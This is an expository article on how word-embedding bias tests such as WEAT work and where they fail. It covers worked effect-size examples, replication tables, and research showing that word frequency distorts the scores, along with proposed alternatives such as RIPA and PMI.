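Suppose X and Y have only two words each. The X words have associations of 0.10 and 0.06, and the Y words 0.02 and −0.02. The sums are 0.16 and 0, so S is 0.16. The means are 0.08 and 0, so they differ by 0.08. The four values have a standard deviation of about 0.052, and d is 0.08 / 0.052, or about 1.55.

This calculation uses the sample standard deviation, which divides the sum of the squared deviations by one less than the number of words, as *Understanding the Origins of Bias in Word Embeddings* (2018) specifies. Schröder and colleagues divide by the full number of words, which would make d about 1.79 here. With 16 or more target words, the choice changes d by at most about 3 per cent.

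There are six ways to divide four words into two pairs, if it matters which pair is X:

| Associations of the words placed in X | S |
|---|---|
| 0.10 and 0.06 (the actual X) | 0.16 |
| 0.10 and 0.02 | 0.08 |
| 0.10 and −0.02 | 0 |
| 0.06 and 0.02 | 0 |
| 0.06 and −0.02 | −0.08 |
| 0.02 and −0.02 | −0.16 |

No split gives a larger S than the actual one, so p would be zero under the formula as printed, which counts only strictly larger values. The usual convention also counts the actual split, which makes p 1/6, or about 0.17. That is the smallest p these words could give under this convention, however strong their association.

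Dividing every s by ten reduces the difference in means to 0.008 and the standard deviation to about 0.0052, so d is still 1.55. All six values of S shrink by the same factor, so p stays the same too. An embedding whose target words lean only slightly toward either attribute set can therefore have the same d and p as one whose target words lean ten times as far.

A bigger difference in mean association can produce a smaller d. If the X words have associations of 0.30 and 0.10 and the Y words 0.10 and −0.10, the means differ by 0.20, two and a half times the original difference. But the words within each set now differ more from one another, so d falls to 1.22.

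For sets of equal size the relation has a simple form. Let D be the difference between the two means and W the average variance within the two sets. With the standard deviation that divides by the full number of words,

d = ±2 / √(1 + 4W / D²)

with the sign of D. Only the ratio of W to D² matters. In other words, d measures how cleanly the two sets separate compared with the spread inside them, and the absolute size of the association drops out. The formula also shows why d can't exceed 2, a limit that Schröder and colleagues proved. A test reaches it only when all the words in X have one value of s and all the words in Y have another.

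Two sets can separate cleanly without d reaching its maximum. In the worked example they don't overlap at all, but d is still below 1.73, the maximum for four words with the sample standard deviation. Schröder and colleagues found a similar case when they compared selections of job titles in a small language model. The selection in which stereotypically male and female jobs stood further apart had the lower d. They recommend using WEAT to confirm that a bias exists but advise against using it to measure how much there is. *The SAME score* (2022) contains similar advice, that a high d is a sure sign of bias but a low one means little. However, even a high d doesn't show that a bias is large enough to matter, since d would be at its maximum if every X word had an association of 0.001 and every Y word had one of −0.001.

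A positive d also doesn't show that the Y words are associated with B. If every s in the example were 0.10 higher, all four words would be closer to A than to B, but d would be the same. Bryson (2017) makes the same point about the IAT in *We Didn't Prove Prejudice Is True (A Role for Consciousness)*. The result of the flower test applies only to the whole arrangement of flowers with pleasant and insects with unpleasant, not to any part of it, though people like to summarize it as "people find flowers more pleasant than insects".

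### What p is a probability of

In the worked example, p measures only how often two pairs would differ as much as the actual ones if these four words were shuffled into pairs at random. *The BIAS Detection Framework* (2024) describes the purpose as making sure that random partitions of the target words do not yield large effects by accident. This check matters because an arbitrary grouping of a few scattered words can easily give a high d.

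But the vectors are the same in every row of the table. The table would still have six rows if the researcher retrained the embedding or doubled the number of web pages it was trained on. The p-value therefore doesn't measure how d would vary with another sample of texts. It also doesn't measure how d would vary with other names, because the psychologists who compiled these lists didn't pick the names at random from a larger population.

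The number of possible splits also limits how small p can get. Six words in each set allow 924 splits, eight allow 12,870, and 25 allow about 126 trillion. The smallest possible p is about 0.001 with six words per set and 0.00008 with eight. List length therefore explains part of the difference between the p of 10⁻⁷ for flowers and insects and the p of 10⁻² for mental and physical illness. Long lists have too many splits to check them all, so researchers draw some at random. Lowe uses 1,000 in *Replication Replication* and warns that the resulting p-values are imprecise.

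Lowe's package also offers an alternative that shows more of the uncertainty. It draws words at random, with replacement, from each of the four lists and calculates the difference between the means, without dividing by a standard deviation. Repeating this 300 times gives an interval around the difference. The interval reflects uncertainty from the choice of attribute words as well as target words, though still not from the choice of texts. In the worked example the difference is 0.08, and it would shrink to 0.008 if every s were a tenth as large.

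### The ten tests

Caliskan and colleagues looked for IATs that concerned general attitudes in society and used words, not pictures. They found eight, and added two tests using names from a hiring experiment. The p-values in the table are for the GloVe results and are rounded up. The last column gives the results of a rerun on the word2vec embedding of Google News that Bolukbasi and colleagues had used.

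| Target words | Attribute words | IAT d | WEAT d (GloVe) | p | WEAT d (word2vec) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flowers / insects | Pleasant / unpleasant | 1.35 | 1.50 | 10⁻⁷ | 1.54 |
| Instruments / weapons | Pleasant / unpleasant | 1.66 | 1.53 | 10⁻⁷ | 1.63 |
| European-American / African-American names | Pleasant / unpleasant | 1.17 | 1.41 | 10⁻⁸ | 0.58 |
| The same, names from the hiring experiment | Pleasant / unpleasant | none | 1.50 | 10⁻⁴ | 1.24 |
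| The same, names from the hiring experiment | Pleasant / unpleasant, shorter lists | none | 1.28 | 10⁻³ | 0.72 |
| Men's / women's names | Career / family | 0.72 | 1.81 | 10⁻³ | 1.89 |
| Maths / arts | Male / female terms | 0.82 | 1.06 | 0.018 | 0.97 |
| Science / arts | Male / female terms | 1.47 | 1.24 | 10⁻² | 1.24 |
| Mental / physical disease | Temporary / permanent | 1.01 | 1.38 | 10⁻² | 1.30 |
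| Young / old people's names | Pleasant / unpleasant | 1.42 | 1.21 | 10⁻² | −0.08 |

Each association found in GloVe has the same direction as in the corresponding IAT. Flower words are closer than insect words to pleasant words such as *rainbow* and *caress*, relative to unpleasant words such as *filth* and *vomit*. Men's names are more strongly associated with career words than women's names are, and words such as *algebra* are more strongly associated with male terms than words such as *poetry* are.

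The WEAT and IAT results match only in direction. The career test has the smallest d of the eight IATs but the largest of the eight WEATs. Across the eight pairs, the correlation between the IAT and WEAT effect sizes is about −0.14, so the IAT's effect sizes would not have helped predict WEAT's.

The word2vec rerun reproduced most of the results. Caliskan and colleagues report statistically significant and large effects in all but one of the ten tests, though effect sizes of 0.58 and 0.72 fall below 0.8, which they give as the conventional value for a large effect. The exception was the test of young and old people's names, where the association vanished. They attribute this to the smaller corpus, about 100 billion words, in which some of the names are rare. That may be right, but the test of African-American names also lost more than half of its effect size, so the word2vec results alone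 would suggest a weaker racial bias. How much scores depend on word frequency is a question about these measures in general as well as this corpus.

Rare names were also a problem in GloVe, so Caliskan and colleagues kept only 32 of the 50 names in each list from the original race IAT. They dropped African-American names that were too infrequent in the corpus, then randomly deleted the same number of European-American names to keep the sets equal.

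Some of the word lists represent their concepts better than others. The "mental disease" words are *sad*, *hopeless*, *gloomy*, *tearful*, *miserable* and *depressed*, which describe moods more than illnesses. The "physical disease" words include *cancer* and *virus*, and one of the words for permanence is *chronic*, which doctors use to describe diseases but people rarely use to describe moods. The effect size for these lists (d = 1.38) may therefore be very weak evidence of a stigma attached to mental illness.

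### Why the two effect sizes are not comparable

The IAT's effect size is Cohen's d, a standard measure in psychology. Caliskan and Lewis give it as

d = (mean time in the incompatible block − mean time in the compatible block) / pooled standard deviation

where the compatible block is the one in which, say, flowers share a key with pleasant words. The times are logarithms of people's reaction times. A d of 0.72 on the career test describes how much slower about 39,000 people were with one pairing than with the other, compared with the variation in their times. WEAT's d of 1.81 describes how 16 first names lie in one embedding. It doesn't follow that web text is two and a half times as sexist as the people who took the IAT.

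WEAT's effect size and Cohen's d also have different denominators. Cohen's d uses the pooled standard deviation, which averages the spread within each set of words and leaves out the difference between the sets. WEAT uses the standard deviation across both sets combined, which includes that difference, so its effect size has a maximum and Cohen's d does not. The four words in the worked example would have a Cohen's d of about 2.83, against 1.55 for WEAT. With eight words in each set and the sample standard deviation, the highest possible WEAT score is about 1.94, so the career result of 1.81 is close to the maximum.

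Caliskan and colleagues wrote that the "subjects" in their experiments are words, not people, and that they could not observe variation between subjects or between trials. They suggested that, at best, the test measures something like the average association among everyone who contributed to the corpus. The same average could result if nearly every writer leaned slightly one way, or if a minority leaned heavily and the rest not at all. Researchers can distinguish these cases with the IAT because it produces a score for each person.

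The people who write text on the web are also not a sample of any particular population, and IAT participants are not always one either. The career, maths and age results come from *Harvesting Implicit Group Attitudes and Beliefs From a Demonstration Web Site* (2002), for which Nosek, Banaji and Greenwald collected over 600,000 completed tasks from visitors to a website between October 1998 and April 2000.

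Despite this warning, GESIS's beginners' tutorial *Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT)* advises readers to interpret the effect size in the same way as Cohen's d. The tutorial reproduces the maths and arts result almost exactly, with a d of 1.055. A student who follows its advice will compare that score with the usual thresholds of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8, which psychologists set for a different ratio.

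### WEFAT and the facts of employment

Caliskan and colleagues also wanted to know whether vectors carry information about the world as well as stereotypes. For this they devised the Word Embedding Factual Association Test (WEFAT), which has one set of target words, W, and a number from outside the embedding for each of them, such as the percentage of workers in an occupation who are women. The score for a word w is

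s(w, A, B) = [mean of cos(w, a) over A − mean of cos(w, b) over B] / standard deviation of cos(w, x) over all x in A and B

Each word gets its own effect size. The numerator is WEAT's association for a single word, and the denominator is the spread of that word's cosines with all the attribute words. The researcher then tests whether the effect sizes rise and fall with the outside numbers.

For 50 occupations, with female terms as A and male terms as B, the association scores had a correlation of 0.90 with the share of women in each job. The 2015 employment figures came from the US Bureau of Labor Statistics. Many official job titles have several words, so Caliskan and colleagues shortened these where they could, such as *chemical engineer* to *engineer*, and left out those they couldn't. The occupations' scores in GloVe and word2vec correlated at 0.88.

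They ran the same test on 50 names that both women and men have, such as *Kelly*, *Jordan* and *Casey*, and compared the scores with the names' gender figures from the 1990 US census. Because some names are also ordinary words, like *Will*, they first dropped the fifth of names whose vectors lay farthest from the average of all the name vectors. The correlation was 0.84. Lowe could not work out how they had derived the gender figures from the census, so used Social Security records instead and got a slightly stronger correlation.

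These results are in one way better evidence than the ten WEATs, because they compare the embedding's scores with counts of people. A correlation of 0.90 means that a straight-line relationship with one quantity accounts for about 81 per cent of the variation in the other. But the correlation only measures whether the scores rise with the shares, so it would be exactly as high if the embedding placed every occupation a fixed distance too far towards men.

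Someone told Bryson that the paper had proved that prejudices are true. Bryson replied that it showed only that some biases reflect some aspects of historical reality, and gave a counterexample from Implicit Association Test (IAT) research. People associate good with their right hand and bad with their left much more easily than the reverse, although for centuries hardly anyone in Europe has believed that the left side of the body is bad. But Bryson thinks the occupation result makes credible the hypothesis that stereotypes are real-world regularities that society has decided it wants to change.

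### What the authors concluded about culture

According to the paper's abstract, text corpora contain "recoverable and accurate imprints of our historic biases". The tests support "recoverable" well, since somebody who knew nothing about American society could run the ten tests on the GloVe vectors and get the direction of every IAT result right. The evidence for "accurate" covers occupations and names, where the scores could be checked against other data.

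"Our biases" goes further, because a name can lie close to an unpleasant word for several reasons. The longer unpleasant list includes *jail*, *poverty* and *murder*. Reporting on poverty in Black neighbourhoods could draw African-American names towards *poverty*, even if the reporters wrote with sympathy. The association persisted with the shorter list, which has words like *nasty*, *awful* and *failure* but none of those three, with a d of 1.28 in GloVe and 0.72 in word2vec. So the reporting of crime and poverty probably doesn't explain the whole association, but the test can't determine how much it explains.

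The names in those two tests come from a field experiment by Bertrand and Mullainathan, who sent employers nearly 5,000 résumés that were identical except for the names. Candidates with European-American names were 50 per cent more likely to get an interview. Caliskan and colleagues offer their result as additional evidence that implicit bias explains the difference. The result is equally consistent with deliberate discrimination, because WEAT does not examine employers' decisions.

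The researchers also stress that they replicated every association they tested, and raise the possibility that language reflects all implicit human biases. Eight successes can suggest this but hardly establish it, particularly since they set aside IATs about subgroups of the population. Bryson describes one they could not attempt, from the original IAT study, in which Korean Americans and Japanese Americans each associated their own group's names more easily with pleasant words. To look for this in text, the researchers would have needed to know which parts of the web each group wrote.

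Caliskan and colleagues say that their results add credence to the IAT. The agreement between WEAT and the IAT can also count against the IAT. If a program with no attitudes shows the same pattern as a person, perhaps the person's reaction times come partly from familiarity with the language. Bryson's list of related work includes a 2012 conference paper with a similar claim in its title, that the IAT "reflects shallow linguistic environment and not deep personal attitudes". This reading is compatible with Bryson's own summary, that the IAT's biases are part of an implicit culture which people pass on when they talk. WEAT alone gives no reason to prefer either interpretation, that the agreement supports the IAT or that it counts against it.

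In its boldest claim, the preprint by Caliskan and colleagues raises the possibility in its abstract that mere exposure to everyday language can account for the biases. The discussion turns this into a "null hypothesis" that a prejudiced decision simply results from absorbing statistical regularities along with the language, which should be ruled out before anyone explains the decision by institutions or explicit beliefs. The ten tests provide no evidence for or against placing the burden of proof this way. Bryson wrote in a footnote that they had shown only that children could learn prejudice from language, not that they do. Caliskan and Lewis later pointed out that people's biases almost certainly affect how they write, too, and that surprisingly little research had directly tested the effect of language on learners.

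An earlier draft went further, stating in its title that language corpora "necessarily" contain human biases. Narayanan announced the draft in *Language necessarily contains human biases*, on the blog of CITP, a Princeton research centre, where he wrote that "bias is meaning" and that debiasing a model therefore harms meaning. The computer scientist Hal Daumé III replied in the comments that he found it hard to see gender as part of the definition of *doctor* or *nurse*, however strong the correlation. Schmidt, in *Language is biased*, objected that the draft inferred meaning too readily from similarity in a vector space, when an embedding is only a compressed table of co-occurrences. The objection is fair. Ten tests of English vectors can show that these associations are present, but they cannot support "necessarily", which is a claim about every possible language. The title no longer included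 the word when the paper appeared in *Science*, and Bryson (2016), in *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora necessarily contain human biases*, added a note that all three authors were probably "slightly mortified" by parts of the draft.

Caliskan and colleagues concluded that an AI system that learns enough about language to understand and produce it will also acquire its historic associations, some of them objectionable. As evidence, they used Google Translate. Turkish has a single pronoun, *o*, for *he* and *she*, but Google Translate turned "O bir doktor. O bir hemşire." into "He is a doctor. She is a nurse." They got the same result from Finnish, Estonian, Hungarian and Persian. The example shows a stereotype in the output of a real system, which a WEAT score cannot show, but they did not examine the vectors inside Google's system or test whether changing them would change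 the pronouns.

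## Does a score reflect what the texts say or how often words occur?

An embedding compresses a whole corpus into one set of vectors, so a researcher who finds a high WEAT score can't see which texts produced it. The researcher could delete a document, retrain the embedding and measure how much the score changes, but doing this for every document in a large newspaper archive would take over a million training runs. Marc-Etienne Brunet and colleagues found a faster method in *Understanding the Origins of Bias in Word Embeddings*, and their results are the best evidence that a score reflects what the texts say. Other researchers have since shown that scores also depend on how often the words occur, regardless of what the texts say about them.

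### Tracing a score to its articles

GloVe learns from a table of co-occurrence counts, and the table for a whole corpus is the sum of the tables for its documents. Deleting an article therefore means subtracting a small table from a large one. To estimate where the word vectors would settle afterwards, Brunet and colleagues used influence functions, a technique from statistics. For each word,

new vector ≈ old vector − H⁻¹ × (change in slope)

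The slope refers to that of the training error at the old vector, and it changes when the counts change. The matrix H describes how sharply the error curves there. Brunet and colleagues treated the other parts of the GloVe model as fixed, so they could calculate each word's shift separately. They needed to update only the WEAT words that occurred in the deleted article.

The researchers tried the method on 20 years of *New York Times* articles and on the Simple English Wikipedia, using two of the original tests. One compares science and arts words with male and female terms, and the other compares instruments and weapons with pleasant and unpleasant words. In the *Times*, the science test had an effect size (d) of 1.14. Deleting one typical article changed this by less than the random variation between training runs. The researchers therefore deleted sets of articles, some chosen at random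 and others because the method predicted that they had a large effect, and retrained the embedding several times for each set.

The predictions closely matched the results of retraining, with a squared correlation of at least 0.985 for every combination of corpus and test. Of the 40 chosen sets, 38 changed the score significantly when deleted, compared with two of the 36 random sets. The method underestimated the change when a deletion reversed the score, but still ranked the sets correctly.

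The effects of most of the 50 most influential *Times* articles also made sense to a human reader. Obituaries of male scientists strengthened the association of science with men, and so did "60 New Members Elected to Academy of Sciences", whose list consisted almost entirely of men. Interviews with female doctors and scientists weakened it, as did "For Women in Astronomy, a Glass Ceiling in the Sky". The astronomy article reports discrimination against women in pay and recognition, but it lowers the measured bias because it puts words for women near words for astronomy. The score depends on who is mentioned in connection with science, regardless of whether the article celebrates or deplores the situation.

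A few articles moved the score in the opposite direction from what their content suggests. For example, a guide to events on Long Island raised the score even though it mentioned an astronomy evening run by a group called Woman in Science.

These results show that the score comes from the texts, but from a tiny part of them. Removing 1,000 articles, or 0.07 per cent of the archive, reversed the science result. Removing the 10,000 articles that contributed most, less than 1 per cent of the archive, also cut the score in word2vec from 1.35 to 0.11, although Brunet and colleagues had chosen those articles for their effect on GloVe. The embeddings solved analogies about as well as before. A d of 1.14 is therefore a poor guide to how the typical *Times* article treats women in science.

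Such a small share of the archive can have a large effect because WEAT gives every word on a list equal weight, however rare it is. Many of the most influential articles were about astronomy or contained *hers*, and *astronomy* and *hers* were the rarest words on their lists. The logarithm of a word's frequency had a squared correlation of 0.828 with how far the word's position shifted when articles were removed. A few articles can move a rare word a long way and so shift the list's average, which is a particular risk in small news corpora.

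### Doors and curtains

In the *Times* experiment, rare words made the score fragile. Ethayarajh, Duvenaud and Hirst (2019) proved in *Understanding Undesirable Word Embedding Associations* that frequency can also push a score in one direction for word2vec and GloVe vectors. They call a word neutral between *male* and *female* if it has the same value for both in the table of co-occurrence statistics that the embedding compresses. If the compression is perfect, the word's vector has the same dot product with *male* as with *female*. But WEAT uses cosines, which divide the dot product by the lengths of the vectors, and a vector's length depends on the word's frequency. A neutral word can therefore score as closer to one of the two if *male* and *female* differ in frequency.

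Suppose a neutral word has a vector of length 2 and a dot product of 2 with each of two attribute words, whose vectors have lengths of 4 and 2.5. The cosines are 2 / (2 × 4) = 0.25 and 2 / (2 × 2.5) = 0.40. WEAT gives the neutral word an association of 0.25 − 0.40 = −0.15, entirely because the attribute vectors differ in length. The association is zero only if the two attribute words are equally frequent.

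Ethayarajh and colleagues conclude that WEAT systematically overestimates bias. Their proof supports a slightly weaker claim, that WEAT can find bias in a neutral word. If a word does lean towards the attribute word with the longer vector, the same distortion makes the lean look smaller.

They also suggest that the problem often goes unnoticed in gender tests because words such as *man* and *woman* are about equally frequent in most corpora. *The Undesirable Dependence on Frequency of Gender Bias Metrics* (Valentini, Fernandez Slezak and colleagues, 2023) reports counts from the English Wikipedia that cast doubt on this. *Boy* and *girl* are close in frequency, but *man* is almost twice as frequent as *woman*, and *he* occurs 11.8 million times against 3.5 million for *she*.

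The other flaw that Ethayarajh and colleagues proved concerns very short lists. With one word in each of the four lists, d is always 2 or −2, however small the difference between the cosines. By choosing the attribute words, they could get almost any result they liked:

| Target words | Attribute words | Test statistic | d | Apparent result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| door / curtain | masculine / feminine | 0.021 | 2 | *door* is more male |
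| door / curtain | woman / man | 0.071 | 2 | *door* is more female |
| dog / cat | masculine / feminine | 0.063 | 2 | *dog* is more male |
| dog / cat | womanly / manly | 0.001 | 2 | *dog* is more female |

All four results have a p-value of zero, but this is uninformative with only two target words. Researchers would not publish a test with only "door" and "curtain" as target words, and the lists in the original gender tests have about eight words each. Longer lists make d harder to manipulate, but the choice of words can still affect it.

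### RIPA and what word2vec adds

Ethayarajh and colleagues proposed the relational inner product association (RIPA) as a replacement. It uses the gender direction of Bolukbasi and colleagues but leaves the word vectors at their original lengths:

RIPA(w) = w · b

Here b is the gender direction, and the sign shows which way the word leans. If a single pair of words, x and y, defines the direction and the compression is perfect, then in word2vec

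RIPA(w) = k × log [p(w | x) / p(w | y)]

where p(w | x) is the probability of finding w near x, and k depends on x, y and the model but not on w. Under these ideal conditions RIPA measures how much more likely a word is to occur near *man* than near *woman*. The factor k also shrinks towards zero if x and y are unrelated, so an ill-matched pair can't create a large association merely because its words are far apart.

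The formula lets researchers check the embedding against its corpus. Ethayarajh and colleagues trained word2vec on Wikipedia and calculated each word's gender association twice, once from the vectors and once from the co-occurrence counts. The table gives the average size of the association, ignoring its direction.

| Words | In the corpus | In the embedding |
|---|---|---|
| Gendered by definition, such as *queen* (164 words) | 0.231 | 0.522 |
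| Stereotyped, such as *nurse* (68 words) | 0.253 | 0.450 |
| Neutral, chosen at random (200 words) | 0.125 | 0.119 |

Word2vec more than doubled the gender association of words gendered by definition and raised that of stereotyped words by over three quarters, but on average it did not make neutral words more gendered than they were in the text. *Nurse* went from −0.190 in the corpus to −1.047 in the embedding (negative values mean an association with women). *Doctor* was slightly associated with women in the corpus, at −0.135, and less so in the embedding, at −0.059.

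The corpus figures depend on two constants that the researchers had to estimate, so the exact amount of amplification is uncertain. But an error in the overall scale would affect all three groups in the same proportion, so it could not explain why only two of them grew.

Ethayarajh and colleagues attribute the growth to shared neighbours. *King* is close to *man* partly because the two words occur together and partly because they occur near many of the same words. In a compressed space, these shared neighbours bring the two closer than their own co-occurrences would justify. Researchers who study bias usually test stereotyped words such as *nurse* and *engineer* rather than randomly chosen ones, and for stereotyped words the embedding tends to exaggerate the associations in the text.

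### Anti-Black bias in 214 metropolitan areas

An exaggerated score could still be useful for comparing places or newspapers, if the ones with more prejudice got higher scores. In *Negative Associations in Word Embeddings Predict Anti-black Bias across Regions* (2022), van Loon, Giorgi and colleagues tested this with 1.12 billion tweets from 214 US metropolitan areas. They trained a word2vec model on about a million tweets drawn equally from all the areas, then continued the training separately for each area on 500,000 local tweets, so that the vectors could reflect local usage. They ran WEAT on each area's vectors, using the names and the pleasant and unpleasant words from the 2017 study, and averaged the scores over five repetitions. A higher score meant that Black names were more strongly associated with unpleasant words, relative to White names.

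They compared the scores with five measures of racial animus. Implicit bias was the average IAT score of people in the area who had taken the test on a public website. Explicit bias was how much more warmly the same people said they felt towards White Americans than towards Black Americans. Racial resentment and opposition to affirmative action came from the White respondents to a national survey. The fifth measure was residential segregation.

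The table gives standardized regression coefficients, which in the first row are simply correlations. The standard controls include poverty, education, population and region.

| Controls | Implicit bias | Explicit bias | Racial resentment | Opposition to affirmative action | Residential segregation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.23 | 0.23 | −0.19 | −0.23 | −0.19 |
| Standard | 0.22 | 0.14 | −0.10 | −0.18 | −0.12 |
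| Black share of population | 0.12 | 0.16 | −0.09 | −0.12 | −0.12 |
| Relative frequency of Black names | 0.06 | 0.10 | −0.05 | −0.08 | −0.12 |

Every coefficient in the first two rows, for implicit and explicit bias, is statistically significant. But the other three correlations have the wrong sign. Areas where White people expressed more racial resentment had lower scores for anti-Black bias. A researcher who had looked only at the first two rows might have concluded that Twitter reveals regional prejudice.

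Van Loon and colleagues then also controlled for Black names as a share of all the test's names in an area's tweets. The coefficient for implicit bias fell to 0.06, and none of the five coefficients remained significant.

They explain this by noting that people use positive words more often than negative ones, and that embeddings tend to place words of similar frequency near each other. A rare name therefore ends up nearer to unpleasant words even if nobody has written anything unpleasant about people with that name. Black names are rarer in tweets from areas where fewer Black people live, so those areas get high scores for anti-Black bias.

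More frequent words tend to be rated as more pleasant, but the tendency is weak. *Gender Bias in Word Embeddings* (Caliskan, Ajay and colleagues, 2022) found a correlation of 0.23 between frequency and pleasantness across nearly 20,000 English words. But the regional correlations are also weak, so a small distortion could have produced them. Even before any controls, the WEAT scores accounted for only about 5 per cent of the variation in implicit bias between areas.

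The same explanation may account for the mixed signs. The IAT averages include everyone who took the test, and areas with more Black residents probably have more Black test-takers, who are less likely to favour White people. The survey measures exclude Black respondents. If White resentment is higher where more Black people live, a score that mostly reflects how rare Black names are will rise with implicit bias and fall with resentment, as this one did.

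Controlling for name frequency removed most of the correlation for implicit bias and the two survey measures. Van Loon and colleagues conclude that name frequency explains all the correlations, but this goes too far for segregation. That coefficient fell only from −0.19 to −0.12, the same value as with the standard controls. It was no longer significant, but with 214 areas that doesn't show there is no relationship.

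### Shuffling Wikipedia

A regression can't prove that frequency caused the scores, because areas where Black names are rare differ in many other ways. Valentini and colleagues settled the question for gender with an experiment. They shuffled the 1.7 billion words of the English Wikipedia into random positions. Every word kept its frequency but lost its context, so *nurse* was no more likely to occur near *she* than by chance. They trained word2vec and GloVe on each of five shuffled versions and measured every word's association with the usual male and female terms.

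In shuffled Wikipedia text, where a sound measure of stereotypes would find nothing, more frequent words scored as more male, and the effect was large for words that occurred more than about 10,000 times. Rare words tended to score as female in GloVe and slightly male in word2vec. The pattern was similar in unshuffled Wikipedia and in pretrained embeddings. The 3,000 or so most frequent words tended to score as male in the pretrained GloVe vectors, as did the top 100 in word2vec.

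Valentini and colleagues propose that this happens because male pronouns and nouns are more frequent, so other frequent words end up near them. If so, the distortion would affect any comparison between a common group of words and a rare one.

The same research group tested this by changing the frequency of one word at a time. In *Investigating the Frequency Distortion of Word Embeddings* (2022), Valentini, Sosa and colleagues randomly deleted sentences containing *he* until the word occurred 1 million, 100,000 or 10,000 times instead of nearly 12 million. Because the remaining sentences were a random sample, *he* still appeared in the same kinds of contexts, and the frequency of *she* barely changed. They then measured how strongly 4,384 words were associated with *she* or *he*.

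Changing how often the pronouns occurred moved frequent words in GloVe towards the more frequent pronoun and rare words towards the rarer one. Once *he* was rare enough, *war* and *battle* looked more female than *hostess*, and *lioness* looked more male than *wrestler*. In fastText, every word ended up leaning female. Word2vec was less affected, and only its most frequent words shifted much. Changing the frequency of *european* in a comparison with *african*, or of *poor* in a comparison with *rich*, had similar effects.

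Changing the training settings did not stop similarity from depending on word frequency, which it did in all 78 embeddings trained on shuffled text with different window sizes and other options. In shuffled text, the two directions along which the vectors varied most also reflected frequency. This pattern is related to anisotropy, the crowding of vectors into a few directions.

Valentini and colleagues found the same dependence on word frequency when they replaced the cosine with the straight-line distance between vectors, so division by vector length is not the whole problem. RIPA is therefore a less certain remedy than its formula suggests. It avoids the distortion that Ethayarajh and colleagues identified, but its derivation assumes perfect compression, and the shuffled texts show that trained vectors contain patterns absent from the co-occurrences. Running RIPA on a shuffled corpus would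 show how much of the problem it solves.

A researcher who wants to keep using WEAT can choose word lists with similar average frequencies, or duplicate documents before training until the two groups of words are equally common. Both are difficult when each list has many words. Dropping the rarest names, as Caliskan and colleagues did in 2017, doesn't make the remaining names equally frequent.

Another option is to check whether a result holds among words of similar frequency. *The Male Abstraction Bias in Internet Culture and Large Language Models* (2026) reports that abstract words have more masculine associations than concrete ones in language models. The association had the same direction in 10 of 12 models after controlling for word frequency, and in 11 of 12 among the least frequent fifth of words. Frequency alone is therefore unlikely to explain the association.

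*Statistical Uncertainty in Word Embeddings* (2024) describes GloVe-V, a method that estimates how uncertain each word's position is and uses those estimates to calculate the uncertainty of the WEAT score. The researchers could then measure anti-Asian bias in a century of American texts without dropping rare surnames, because a rare name widened the score's uncertainty interval. The interval shows how imprecise a score is, but it would not correct an error that affects all rare words in the same direction.

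### Going back to counts

Since the trouble arises between the counts and the vectors, a researcher could skip the vectors. Valentini, Rosati and colleagues (2021), in *On the interpretation and significance of bias metrics in texts*, proposed measuring bias with pointwise mutual information, the statistic that word2vec compresses. They subtract a word's PMI with one group of words from its PMI with another:

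bias(w) = PMI(w, A) − PMI(w, B) = log [p(w | A) / p(w | B)]

The frequency of w cancels out, and the division inside each probability corrects for the frequency of the groups. The same ratio appears in the formula for RIPA, but here it comes directly from the text.

In their Wikipedia corpus, the score for *nurse* was 1.316. Its exponential is 3.73, so *nurse* was 3.73 times as likely to occur near words for women as near words for men. The "male nurse" problem that led Bolukbasi and colleagues to avoid counts doesn't arise here, because the window is ten words and the list includes *she* and *her*.

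The counts also provide a margin of error. If n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of times that w occurs near each group, the 95 per cent confidence interval is approximately

bias(w) ± 1.96 × √(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)

Suppose a word occurs 400 times among a million neighbours of women's words and 300 times among three million neighbours of men's words. Its rates are 0.0004 and 0.0001, a ratio of 4, with a 95% confidence interval of about 3.4 to 4.6. In a corpus a tenth of the size, with 40 and 30 occurrences, the ratio is still 4 but the interval widens to about 2.5 to 6.4. WEAT's p-value would not reflect this difference. Ethayarajh and colleagues called WEAT's notion of significance "disingenuous" because it ignores how often words occur together, and they declined to attach a p-value to RIPA.

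The interval is probably too narrow because it assumes that every co-occurrence is an independent observation, but one biography of a nurse may contain *nurse* and *she* a dozen times. Resampling whole documents would give a more accurate interval.

Valentini and colleagues compared the measure with embeddings on the two tasks for which Caliskan and colleagues had outside data. Those data were the share of women in each occupation and among people with each name.

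| Correlation with | word2vec | GloVe | PMI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women's share of occupations | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.69 |
| Women's share of names | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.78 |

PMI, the simpler measure, did almost as well as the embeddings on these tasks and much better on the shuffling test. In the shuffled Wikipedia, its scores showed no clear dependence on word frequency, though Valentini and colleagues found a slight lean towards men at all frequencies.

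PMI's weakness is that it counts only direct co-occurrences. If a newspaper writes about female *physicists* and the list contains only *scientist*, PMI misses the connection, while an embedding can capture it because the two words have similar neighbours. Brunet and colleagues found that some of the most influential *Times* articles contained none of the science or arts words from the test, only synonyms. A researcher using PMI has to add the synonyms to the list, and in a small corpus many of the counts will be zero. But anyone can check a PMI score by reading the passages behind it. For a claim about what a set of texts says, PMI is therefore the better starting point, and an embedding score that differs from it needs an explanation.

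### When rarity is itself a finding

Some researchers treat the link between frequency and gender as a finding rather than a distortion. Caliskan, Ajay and colleagues found that, in the GloVe embedding of web pages used in the 2017 study, 93 of the 100 most frequent words were closer to male terms than to female ones, as were 77 per cent of the top 1,000 and 55 per cent of the top 100,000. They take this as direct evidence of a "masculine default", meaning that men are the standard case in the language.

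They support this reading with psychological research. People tend to judge a name more famous if they have seen it before, and to like things more after repeated exposure. A group that texts rarely mention may therefore seem less important or less likeable to readers, even if every mention is friendly. On this view, a measure that removes the effect of frequency also removes part of the bias.

The argument about exposure is reasonable, but the 77 per cent is weak evidence for it. Caliskan, Ajay and colleagues used the same eight male and eight female terms as Valentini and colleagues, who found that frequent words leaned male even in texts with no meaningful contexts. Without results from a shuffled version of the same web pages, nobody can tell how much of the 77 per cent reflects the contexts in which frequent words occur.

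Valentini and colleagues agree that the rarity of words for women is "a type of bias in itself", and point out that a researcher can measure it by counting. In Wikipedia, *he* is more than three times as frequent as *she*, which reflects whom the encyclopedia covers. A cosine similarity adds no information about this imbalance and mixes it with how the articles portray women.

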